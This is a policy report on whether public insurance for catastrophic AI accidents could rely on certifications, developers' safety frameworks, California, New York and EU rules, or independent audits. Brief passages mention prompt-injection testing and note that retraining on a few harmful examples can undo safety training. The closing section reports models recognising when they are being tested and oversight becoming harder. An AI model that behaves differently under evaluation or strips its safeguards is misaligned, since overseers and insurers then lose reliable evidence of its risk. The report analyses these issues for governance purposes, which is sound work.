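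Both kinds of evidence are useful to an insurer offering a year's cover. A behaviour test is more direct evidence about the current model, but a process check can also be evidence about models the developer has yet to build, since the developer will probably review them in the same way.

ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard, is mainly about process. It sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures it uses to govern AI. An assessor might check whether the organisation has assessed its risks, put someone in charge of them and reviewed the results. Each organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies could both hold the certificate while running very different risks.

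AIUC-1, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's standard for AI agents, combines the two approaches. It has more than 50 controls covering data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. On the process side, BSI, a certification body, audits the organisation's governance, policies and operational controls, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Sensiba, an audit firm, describes technical tests for false statements, data leaks, unsafe use of software tools and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The customer fixes the weaknesses, Sensiba writes the audit report, and the underwriting company issues the certificate. Quarterly checks repeat the technical tests between annual audits.

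A pass is reasonable evidence that an agent met the standard's requirements when the auditors checked it. BSI also claims that certification helps show an agent is safe enough for business use. The certificate applies to the agent, which a hospital's software supplier might have built on another company's model. Even if BSI is right, the government would learn little from the certificate about whether the model's developer could prevent theft of the model or control more powerful versions that it uses internally.

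The podcast episode *AIUC-1*, whose guests were the company's co-founder Rajiv Dattani and an auditor from Schellman, argues for the scheme partly on the grounds that insurance gives the tester a financial stake in getting the tests right. This is an advantage over a certifier that loses nothing when it is wrong. But specialist AI insurers cover at most $50 million per customer, so they have little financial reason to look for dangers large enough to reach the public layer.

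### A kept promise and a broken one

Two imaginary developers, Alder and Birch, each release five models a year. Alder promises only to publish its test results before each release, and always does. Birch promises to have outside experts attack each model's safeguards and to fix the flaws they find. It keeps this promise for four models but skips the testing for the fifth because a competitor is about to launch.

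Suppose each model would add 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of an $11 billion accident, and Birch's extra step halves that. Alder then has a 1 per cent chance of such an accident each year, and Birch has a 0.6 per cent chance. The public layer's expected cost is $100 million a year for Alder and $60 million for Birch. Both have a framework, and a grader would probably prefer Birch's. But an auditor who checked only whether each company kept its promises would pass Alder and fail Birch, so the government would turn Birch away and insure Alder, even though Alder is riskier.

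Birch's lapse could still be serious. If the fifth model was far more capable than the others and accounted for 0.9 of the 1 percentage point of risk, Birch's total risk would be 0.95 per cent, only slightly lower than Alder's. An AAL-2 auditor could read Birch's release records and interview its staff to find out which step it skipped and why, which a pass or fail on compliance alone would not show.

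Real breaches also vary in importance. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed several cases in which it had not fully followed its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, which probably made no difference to safety. Some of its tests also left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step. This is more worrying because it could make a dangerous model look harmless, though Anthropic judged the risk to be minimal. Anthropic started tracking the missing techniques, and dealt with the lateness partly by changing the rule to allow six months between tests instead of three.

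Birch could do the same. If public cover depended only on keeping promises, Birch's easiest way to qualify would be to delete the promise it had broken.

### When a developer can rewrite its own standard

Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped this commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from more ambitious measures that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry but will not adopt alone. Anthropic still promises to delay a sufficiently powerful model when it has a clear lead over competitors, or when it has strong evidence that all of them have adequate safeguards and it does not yet match them.

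Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its thresholds for dangerous capabilities had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was clearly low, but those tests did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Governments had become less interested in safety rules, and one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards that future models would need. Anthropic also argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace.

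Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* treats the change as a matter of trust, because Anthropic had gone back on earlier commitments. Williams and Freund worry in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks and gives other companies an excuse to weaken their own promises. By July, the Future of Life Institute had found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause, though it had not shown that Anthropic's decision was the cause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it.

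However, Williams and Freund became more favourable after studying the new policy. They point out that the old commitment let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. It also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. The new policy kept existing safeguards in place and added regular reports on the overall risk from Anthropic's models, including some that it uses only internally. Williams and Freund would rather have an honest account of what a company will do than a promise it will not keep. This is a good argument for public disclosure, but it does not help an insurer much, because a developer could be honest about a risk that taxpayers should not be covering.

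The revision also shows that an insurer would have little control over a standard the insured company writes. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of the company's governance structure. Anthropic published five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. If the company had bought a one-year insurance policy on 1 February that required it to follow its current framework, the terms would have changed five times before the insurance policy was half over.

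Some of these changes strengthened outside scrutiny. Since April, the trust has been able to demand an external review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewers. Otherwise, a review is compulsory only if the report covers a model above the threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic's officers and governing bodies decide whether both conditions are met. The July version also narrowed the threshold, which can affect when a review is compulsory. One way to cross the threshold is for AI to dramatically accelerate AI progress, and Anthropic clarified that this would not count if other factors slowed progress enough to keep the overall pace steady.

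Anthropic commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but the review excludes "substantive outcomes". It would help show whether the company follows its framework, but not whether the framework is adequate or reduces risk. Anthropic also grades its own progress towards its safety goals. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October the company met a goal to build an automated system that finds weaknesses in its biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as the participants in its public bug bounty programme. Anthropic set the target, built the system and made the comparison.

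A company can weaken its safety promises and still act cautiously. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping its general commitment, so that safety and security measures could keep up. An insurer that had looked only at the policy's text would not have predicted the pause. It also could not have relied on the pause lasting, since the company was free to end it.

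An insurer could name a version of the framework in its contract and require the developer to ask the insurer before weakening it. This would stop a developer from deleting a promise mid-year, but it could also lock in outdated tests, and the parties would have to agree on which changes count as weakening. It would not help if the original version was inadequate, so someone other than the developer also has to set a minimum. Anthropic accepts this in its policy, which suggests that third parties should ideally decide whether developers' safety arguments are good enough. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also calls for legislation on risk assessments, audits and evaluators embedded in AI companies, and describes Anthropic's steps in that direction as voluntary.

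## California, New York and EU rules as eligibility standards

A government could base its eligibility test for public cover on existing rules instead of letting developers write their own. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all set out what frontier developers should do about severe risks. A backstop statute could adopt any of them in a single line, for instance by limiting cover to companies that comply with SB 53. How much this would protect taxpayers depends on what compliance requires.

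### What the rules require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it was the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI safety, and Newsom described it as a blueprint for other states. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), applies to any company that uses more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a general-purpose model. Most duties fall on large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

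A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks from models it uses internally. With each new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A frontier developer with less revenue needs no framework, and its report on a new model can be limited to basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses.

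SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only three kinds of incident:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
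- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's law is now very similar to California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators would amend it, as the law firm Cooley explains in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). She signed the amended version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), on 27 March 2026. It uses California's thresholds and definition of catastrophic risk, but requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the ten subjects and gives them much less time to report an incident.

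New York also requires large developers to register by filing a disclosure statement and paying their share of the cost of oversight before they may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement contains only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact details. A company that operates without one can face a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus its unpaid share.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of the most capable general-purpose models they offer in the EU. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold, and it sets no minimum revenue. Companies can show compliance by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits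 signatories to adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework that defines tiers of risk, the safeguards needed at each tier and the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. They must apply those criteria before releasing a model and, if the risk is unacceptable, add safeguards and assess it again.

The EU definition of systemic risk sets no threshold in deaths or money. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes the European Commission's examples, which include easier development of chemical or biological weapons, loss of control over a model, and threats to fundamental rights.

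| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status, December 2026 | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Act in force; code voluntary |
| Training threshold | 10²⁶ calculations | 10²⁶ calculations | 10²⁵ calculations (presumption) |
| Revenue above which a framework is compulsory | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Severe risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of property damage, in three kinds of incident | Same as California | Systemic risk, with no numerical minimum |
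| Framework | Public, with permitted redactions | Public and detailed, with permitted redactions | Unredacted copy for the EU's AI Office |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | "Without undue delay" under the Act |
| Outside evaluation | Describe any use of it | Describe any use of it | Required, with two exceptions |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

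Both states also require a developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and DeepSeek are not on the list, but the AI Act still applies to any sufficiently powerful model they offer in the EU, and they would have to show compliance another way. Under the Act's timetable, these duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them with fines began a year later.

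New York was still building its enforcement staff in the weeks before its law took effect. The oversight office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*) and opened registration on 10 November. A week later, the state attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit, which was also still hiring (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

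### The audit requirements that lawmakers dropped

Neither state requires an outside audit, though bills in both states once included that requirement. SB 53's predecessor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), passed both houses in August 2024. It would have made developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, but Newsom vetoed it. An early version of SB 53 delayed the audit requirement until 2030, and a later amendment removed it.

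The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) explains that legislators narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Under another change, developers send California's emergency services office confidential summaries of their assessments of internal models instead of publishing the assessments.

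In New York, the RAISE Act as introduced also required third-party auditors, but legislators removed that requirement before the final negotiations with Governor Hochul, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). An early 2025 text from the New York State Senate also required a developer to write its safety protocol specifically enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it. The amended law drops that provision and requires detail, but not promises that an outsider could check. For example, a developer could describe at length how it "considers" outside advice, and an auditor hired later would have nothing definite to test.

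Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's own memorandum on the original act, in which she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Matching California's text made the obligations more predictable for developers but did not restore the lost provision.

The EU kept outside testing in a weaker form. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the first draft called for independent experts to test models before release and suggested the AI Office and third parties as testers. The final text requires independent external evaluators, but according to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* entry in Kris Yotam's wiki, a signatory is exempt if it shows either that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies or that it could not find a qualified evaluator.

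Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits, so it would be a better source than California or New York law for an American backstop's audit requirement.

### Whether compliance implies a level of safety

The California committee acknowledged that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards". The law requires a developer to explain its approach and follow it, so compliance depends on what the developer promised. In the earlier example, Alder promised only to publish its test results, while Birch promised to have experts attack its models and then skipped one test. Alder could comply with SB 53 if it worded its approach to the other subjects suitably, while Birch would be in breach even though its models were safer.

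The ban on misleading statements helps a little, because Alder could not tell the public that its risk was negligible without a reasonable basis for believing so. But the ban exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, and a developer that has done little testing may sincerely believe its model is harmless.

The EU chapter comes closer to requiring a level of safety, because a signatory must decide that a model's risks are acceptable before releasing it. The signatory writes the criteria but must justify them to a regulator that has the full text. The framework must also be at least state of the art, so the AI Office has grounds to object if a company falls well behind its competitors. But this standard is relative. SaferAI rated every company's risk management as weak or worse in 2025, so a developer could match the best of them and still be a poor risk for a $20 billion public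 layer.

A signature alone is weak evidence that a company has a sound safety framework. xAI signed the safety chapter, but the Future of Life Institute gave its framework only a D. Mistral also signed, and the institute found no published framework. Mistral might have given one privately to the AI Office, or it might not have had a model powerful enough to need one, and a government that used signatures as its test would not know which.

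### Who would confirm that a developer complies

An insurer using one of these laws as an eligibility standard would need someone to confirm which developers comply. No California or New York agency has to certify compliance. The insurer could treat each developer as compliant until the attorney general wins a case against that developer, but some breaches will go unnoticed for years.

New York will publish a list of large developers that have filed disclosure statements. Being on the list means only that a developer has registered, not that the state has approved it.

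In California, employees are probably the best source of information about hidden breaches. SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff responsible for managing critical safety risks who report a violation or a serious danger to the authorities. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection excludes contractors, whom an earlier version of the bill covered. Reporting also depends on an employee knowing about the breach and being willing to disclose it. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions.

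New York could become stricter without a new law, since its oversight office may add reporting and publication requirements. Hochul said in September that the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch" to shut a model down. In November she announced a state centre that will independently test frontier systems (Spangler, 2026, *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*). Its researchers will examine whether systems are secure and whether people can manipulate them (CBS News, 2026, *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*). The centre could eventually give an insurer the evidence that disclosure laws do not, but the RAISE Act does not require developers to give the centre access to unreleased models.

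The EU's AI Office receives the most information. Signatories must give it their unredacted frameworks and report on the measures they have taken. They must also regularly assess whether they have followed their frameworks, recording each lapse and the reason for it. This record would be very useful to an insurer, but confidentiality rules protect what companies send to the AI Office. A government outside the EU could not count on getting the record from the office, but it could require developers to provide a copy when they apply for cover. Under the code, following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act, so the AI Office does not have to accept that a signatory complies.

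### Losses outside the definitions

The two state laws leave out some of the largest accidents that would reach the public layer, even though their $1 billion threshold happens to equal the private retention in this report's example.

Suppose again that 10,000 businesses use the same model and a defect in it costs each of them $1 million. If the developer is liable for the full $10 billion, the government pays $9 billion. This is the kind of correlated loss that makes insurers reluctant to cover AI, but the developer's framework does not have to mention it. The accident falls outside the definition of catastrophic risk because the model did not help to make a weapon, do anything like a crime or escape anyone's control.

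The opposite mismatch is harmless. An accident that seriously injured 51 people would meet the state definition, but at $5 million a person it would cost $255 million, well below the public layer. The government would have asked the developer to prepare for an accident that the developer's private insurers would pay for.

California's reporting rules also leave a gap that would matter to an insurer. A developer must report the theft of a model only if it leads to death, bodily injury or harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk. If thieves used a stolen model to cause $900 million of property damage without hurting anyone, the developer might not have to tell the state. An insurer would want to know on the day of the theft, while there was still time to limit the damage.

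The revenue threshold creates a more basic problem, because SB 53 does not require a safety framework from frontier developers below it. A developer with $4 billion in assets but only $400 million in annual revenue could comply by publishing a basic report on each model and reporting serious incidents. If compliance were enough for public cover, this company would qualify without a framework, even though it is the kind of company that liability deters least. A backstop would have to require a framework from every applicant, whatever its revenue.

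The EU's definition has fewer gaps. Signatories must look beyond the risks the code names for others that could be systemic, which might include a defect shared by thousands of businesses. But the EU rules also require work on fundamental rights, much of which has little to do with the losses reinsurance would pay, so a developer could fail the EU test for reasons that hardly affect its insurance risk.

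### A developer that passes in California

A third hypothetical developer, Cedar, has $2 billion in revenue and a new model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ calculations. Under its framework, Cedar hires outside evaluators when its own staff think they are needed. The staff test the new model for help with biological weapons, find nothing alarming and see no need for outside evaluators. Cedar publishes a summary of the tests and discloses that no third party took part.

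Cedar has done all that SB 53 requires on outside assessment by describing its approach, following it and disclosing the result. If Cedar had signed the EU code and planned to offer the model in Europe, it would need independent evaluators unless it qualified for an exception.

Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that Cedar's staff have missed a dangerous ability, and that a missed ability has a 50 per cent chance of causing an $11 billion accident within a year. The yearly chance of an accident is then 1 per cent, and the public layer's expected cost is $100 million. If outside evaluators found half of the dangerous abilities that the staff miss, and Cedar fixed them, the expected cost would fall to $50 million. A $600,000 evaluation, the upper estimate for a basic audit, would be worth the fee to taxpayers even if the evaluators found only one missed ability in a hundred, because that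 would reduce the expected cost by $1 million.

But if the evaluation delayed the release by two weeks and the model was expected to earn $1 billion a year, Cedar would lose about $38 million in revenue. With free public cover above $1 billion, the evaluation would reduce the expected loss to Cedar and its insurers by only $5 million. Cedar will therefore skip the evaluation unless it is a condition of cover, even though it would reduce the total expected loss by $55 million. These figures are invented. Evaluators might well find less than half of what staff miss, and they might cause no delay if they could work alongside Cedar's own testers.

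An insurer that copies the EU requirement should think carefully before copying its exceptions. The "similarly safe" exception depends partly on how the two models perform on benchmarks, and models with similar scores can have very different safeguards against misuse. The exception for a developer that cannot find an evaluator is understandable in a regulation, because the shortage is not the developer's fault, but it does not make Cedar's model any safer to insure. The government could wait to cover the model until someone has tested it, or charge more in the meantime.

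### Relying on a law that another legislature can change

A national statute could adopt SB 53 either as it stood on a particular date or as California amends it. Congress has used the second method to apply each state's criminal law on federal land in that state, including changes the state made later, and the Supreme Court upheld this in *United States v. Sharpnack* (1958). The second method is therefore probably lawful in the United States, but it would let California's legislature change who qualifies for federal money.

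If California raised its revenue threshold from $500 million to $5 billion, Cedar would no longer need a framework but would keep its federal cover. Taxpayers across the country, most of whom cannot vote in California, would bear the extra risk. Developers would also have a new reason to lobby California for weaker rules, because an amendment there would loosen the conditions for cover nationwide. The state's rules are quite likely to change, since from January 2027 a state department must recommend each year whether to update SB 53's definitions of frontier models and developers.

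A fixed version avoids this but quickly goes out of date. New York replaced the version of the RAISE Act that Hochul signed in December 2025 about three months later. If Congress had adopted the signed version, developers would then have had to meet the new rules for New York and the old ones for federal cover.

Federal law could also override the state rules. On 11 December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order to challenge state AI laws considered burdensome, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The order cannot repeal state statutes, but Congress can override them. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would do so for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*; Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state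 laws*). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the bill as targeting state laws on AI development, which would probably include SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and an AI safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. No federal statute appears to have overridden either state's law by early December 2026. The dispute continued in late November, when the privacy group EPIC argued that no president or agency could erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

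SB 53 provides that it does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it. If the June draft passed, a condition requiring compliance with SB 53 could have no effect, because developers would have no state duties left to breach. But Tech Times reported that the draft would require audits of the leading developers twice a year. An insurer that could see the audit results might learn more from them than from the state disclosures they replaced.

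A federal reinsurance contract could weaken SB 53 by accident. The law does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer, and public reinsurance could well take the form of such a contract. If the Treasury promised to keep a developer's risk assessments secret and required the developer to do the same, the developer might argue that it no longer had to publish the summaries California requires. The contract would need a clause preserving the developer's state duties.

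### What California's federal recognition rule offers

SB 53 contains a useful model for coordinating two sets of rules, though only for incident reporting. California's emergency services office may designate a federal rule whose reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer that chooses to follow the federal rule then satisfies the state requirement, but it violates California law if it breaks the federal rule. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal rule no longer qualifies.

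New York has almost the same arrangement, but developers must send the state copies of their federal reports. A backstop could use both provisions by setting its own reporting rule and asking the two states to recognise it. A 72-hour deadline would be short enough for both states, but a ten-day deadline only for California. Neither provision covers frameworks or risk assessments, so a developer whose framework had federal approval would still have to meet its state duties.

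A federal insurer could instead write its own minimum standard and designate state or foreign rules that meet it. Developers covered by those rules would not have to prove the same thing twice. If California weakened SB 53, the insurer could withdraw recognition without asking Congress to amend the backstop law. This approach would require an agency with the expertise to compare the rules and the independence to withdraw recognition even if developers objected.

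### Reusing the rules or writing new ones

Large developers already have to write safety frameworks for California, so a backstop that accepted them could start without years of rulemaking. The rules also overlap enough that one framework can serve several governments. New York copied most of California's text, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the EU chapter may indicate which practices will shape expectations elsewhere.

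Linking public cover to SB 53 would also give developers a stronger reason to comply with the law. Losing free public cover, worth $100 million a year to the richer developer in the running example, would cost that developer far more than a $1 million fine. The link would add less incentive under the EU rules, because a developer with $20 billion in turnover could already face a fine of $600 million.

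But these incentives would only reinforce duties that a developer already has, and SB 53 leaves many useful precautions optional. The developer in the running example could comply without adopting the $50 million safety measure that would halve its risk, unless it had promised the measure in its framework. Nearly every large American developer, careful or not, would meet the condition because the law already requires it. The government would take on an expected cost of $100 million a year for each such developer and get very little extra safety.

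A separate standard could address the right losses and require outside evaluation from the start. It would take longer to write, and developers would lobby to weaken it, as opponents of SB 53 successfully did. But a backstop gives the government a better bargaining position than California had, since California offered nothing in exchange for audits. A reinsurer would offer cover that some developers want, although developers with little to lose might still decline it.

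A sensible compromise would be to accept documents prepared for existing laws without treating them as sufficient proof of eligibility. An applicant could submit its California framework, its incident reports and, if it operates in Europe, the unredacted framework it gave the AI Office. The insurer would then add requirements those laws lack. Every applicant, regardless of revenue, would need a framework that addresses correlated business losses as well as weapons and cyberattacks, and an independent evaluation of each new frontier model. Cedar already has most of the documents, so its main new burdens would be the evaluation, any resulting delay, and any fixes the evaluators required.

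## What an audit can and cannot observe about catastrophic risk

If a backstop required an independent evaluation of each frontier model, taxpayers would depend on what the evaluators could see. Auditors can often find out whether a company has told the truth about its safeguards and whether they work. They have much more trouble showing that a catastrophe is unlikely, which is what an insurer most wants to know.

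### Access to the model and to the company

At the start of 2024, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading commercial models could do little more than question a model and study its answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argued that this "black-box" access was too limited. An auditor with grey-box access also sees some of the model's inner workings, such as the probability it gives each possible next word. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves), and lets the auditor retrain it. Outside-the-box access covers the company's training data, code, internal test results and records of how it deploys the system.

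White-box access helps auditors search for failures because they can use the model's weights to calculate which small changes to a question would push it towards a harmful answer, although this is harder for text than for images. With black-box access, they mostly have to guess which questions might draw one out. Auditors with the weights can also retrain the model on a few harmful examples, which can almost entirely undo its safety training. This test shows what thieves could do with a stolen copy, so it matters to an insurer even if customers never see the weights.

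Looking inside a model can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who worries that a model tailors its answers to a user's politics. Black-box tests can only collect examples of the model not doing this. If the model's internal activity contained no trace of whether the user was conservative or liberal, the auditor would have a stronger reason to expect consistent answers. The tools for reading internal activity are still imperfect, so auditors can rarely get this kind of evidence.

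Outside-the-box access helps auditors tell which safeguard stopped a request. Many AI products put a filter in front of the model. When the product refuses to help with a weapon, a black-box tester cannot tell whether the model refused or the filter blocked the request. If the model would have helped without the filter, safety depends on the company never switching the filter off.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Such access requires no knowledge of the model's design and carries less risk of leaks, and the paper describes the results as guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. That guarantee looks much weaker now that some models can distinguish tests from ordinary use.

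Developers worry that deeper access would expose trade secrets or the weights themselves. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses remotely on the developer's servers, without copying the weights, or work in secure rooms on site. The International Atomic Energy Agency already does on-site inspections of nuclear facilities, with more than 300 inspectors. Remote access is less settled, because an auditor might be able to reconstruct the weights from the results of enough analyses. But a developer could reasonably provide a secure room in return for cover worth $100 million a year.

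### What each kind of evidence can support

| What auditors examine | Access they need | What they could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Unredacted policies, risk assessments and test results | Whether the company's public claims match its private ones |
| Staff interviews | Confidential talks with the people who run tests and safeguards | How the company makes decisions, and where practice departs from policy |
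| Security controls | System settings, access logs and permission to attack | Whether particular defences worked during the audit |
| Training records | Training data, code and logs | How the company built the model, and some likely sources of danger |
| Model behaviour | Queries, with and without the product's filters | That the model can do something harmful, if it does so in a test |
| Model internals | Weights, internal activity and the ability to retrain | Whether retraining brings out hidden abilities, and some clues to why the model acts as it does |
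| Internal use | Logs of AI agents working inside the company, and its monitoring systems | What unreleased models are doing, and whether anyone would notice misconduct |

Each kind of evidence has gaps that another can fill. Staff may mistakenly believe that a filter covers every user, and auditors can find the mistake only by checking the system settings. Logs may show that an AI agent deleted a file but not whether an employee asked it to. Auditors can use training records to decide which tests are most worth running. For example, an auditor who finds virology manuals in the training data knows to test for biological knowledge.

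Internal use is the hardest of these for outsiders to observe, because customers never see it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a month-long pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk from AI agents working inside their companies. This is a large change from 2024.

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how quickly access has grown. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided internal documents and written answers, and METR interviewed key employees. In early 2026, METR (2026) received passages that Anthropic had removed from a public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team.

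Most of this access is to documents, data and people. It addresses Casper and colleagues' complaint about outside-the-box evidence better than their complaint about model internals. It also varies widely between reviews, even those by the same evaluator at the same company. If a statute required only "a review by a recognised evaluator", reading one document would satisfy it just as well as spending weeks inside the company.

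### Why clean tests cannot rule out rare disasters

More access does not solve a basic statistical problem. Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of trials, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Auditors who have seen n clean trials can ask how large p could be before such a good result became surprising. By convention, they use a 5 per cent cut-off and solve:

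(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. After 3,000 clean trials, auditors can rule out failure rates above about 1 in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence, but a model that fails once in 2,000 trials could easily have produced the same result.

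Showing that a model's failure rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000 is far too weak for a product with many users. At that rate, a billion conversations a year would mean a million failures. In the running example, a developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing an $11 billion accident. If any of the billion conversations could set off the accident, the chance per conversation is about 1 in 100 billion. Auditors would need 300 billion clean trials to show that the rate was no higher than that.

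Waiting for real experience would not help much either. If each year counts as one trial, the government would need 300 years without an accident to show that the yearly chance of one was below about 1 per cent, and 600 years to show that the $50 million safety measure had halved that chance. Ten similar developers could provide 300 years of experience in 30 years, but only if none of them changed its models.

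The calculation also assumes that trials are independent and resemble real use. If auditors write 3,000 prompts as small variations on 30 scenarios, the results may be little more informative than 30 trials, and the bound could be close to 10 per cent. The prompts may leave out whatever will cause an accident. Auditors in 2026 cannot sample from the requests that a terrorist group will make in 2027, or from the situations an AI agent will encounter in software that nobody has written yet.

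Skilled auditors therefore search for the worst behaviour they can find, which is a much better use of 3,000 attempts than random sampling. The developer can then fix any weakness they find. But if they find none, the 3/n rule no longer applies, because the attempts were not a random sample. The government would instead have to judge how hard the auditors tried and how their skills compare with an attacker's.

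Another approach is to break a disaster into steps that are common enough to test. Suppose thieves try to steal a developer's model in one year out of five, the developer's security fails against one attempt in ten, and half of all successful thefts lead to an $11 billion accident. The yearly chance of an accident by this route is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1 per cent. Auditors can test how often the security fails. If it stopped all 60 independent attempts by testers as skilled as the thieves, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 5 per cent, which would halve the estimated risk.

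This is probably the most useful way for audits to inform an insurer's estimate. However, auditors cannot observe how often thieves will try to steal the model or what they will do with it. The estimate also omits any route to disaster that nobody has thought of, and a careful study of one route could make the total look more certain than it is.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes clean results harder to interpret. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests frontier models before their release. In December, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96 per cent of runs of one test, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered whether it was being evaluated. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) concluded in the technical report on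 the same work, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that several properties that make AI systems easier to oversee were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

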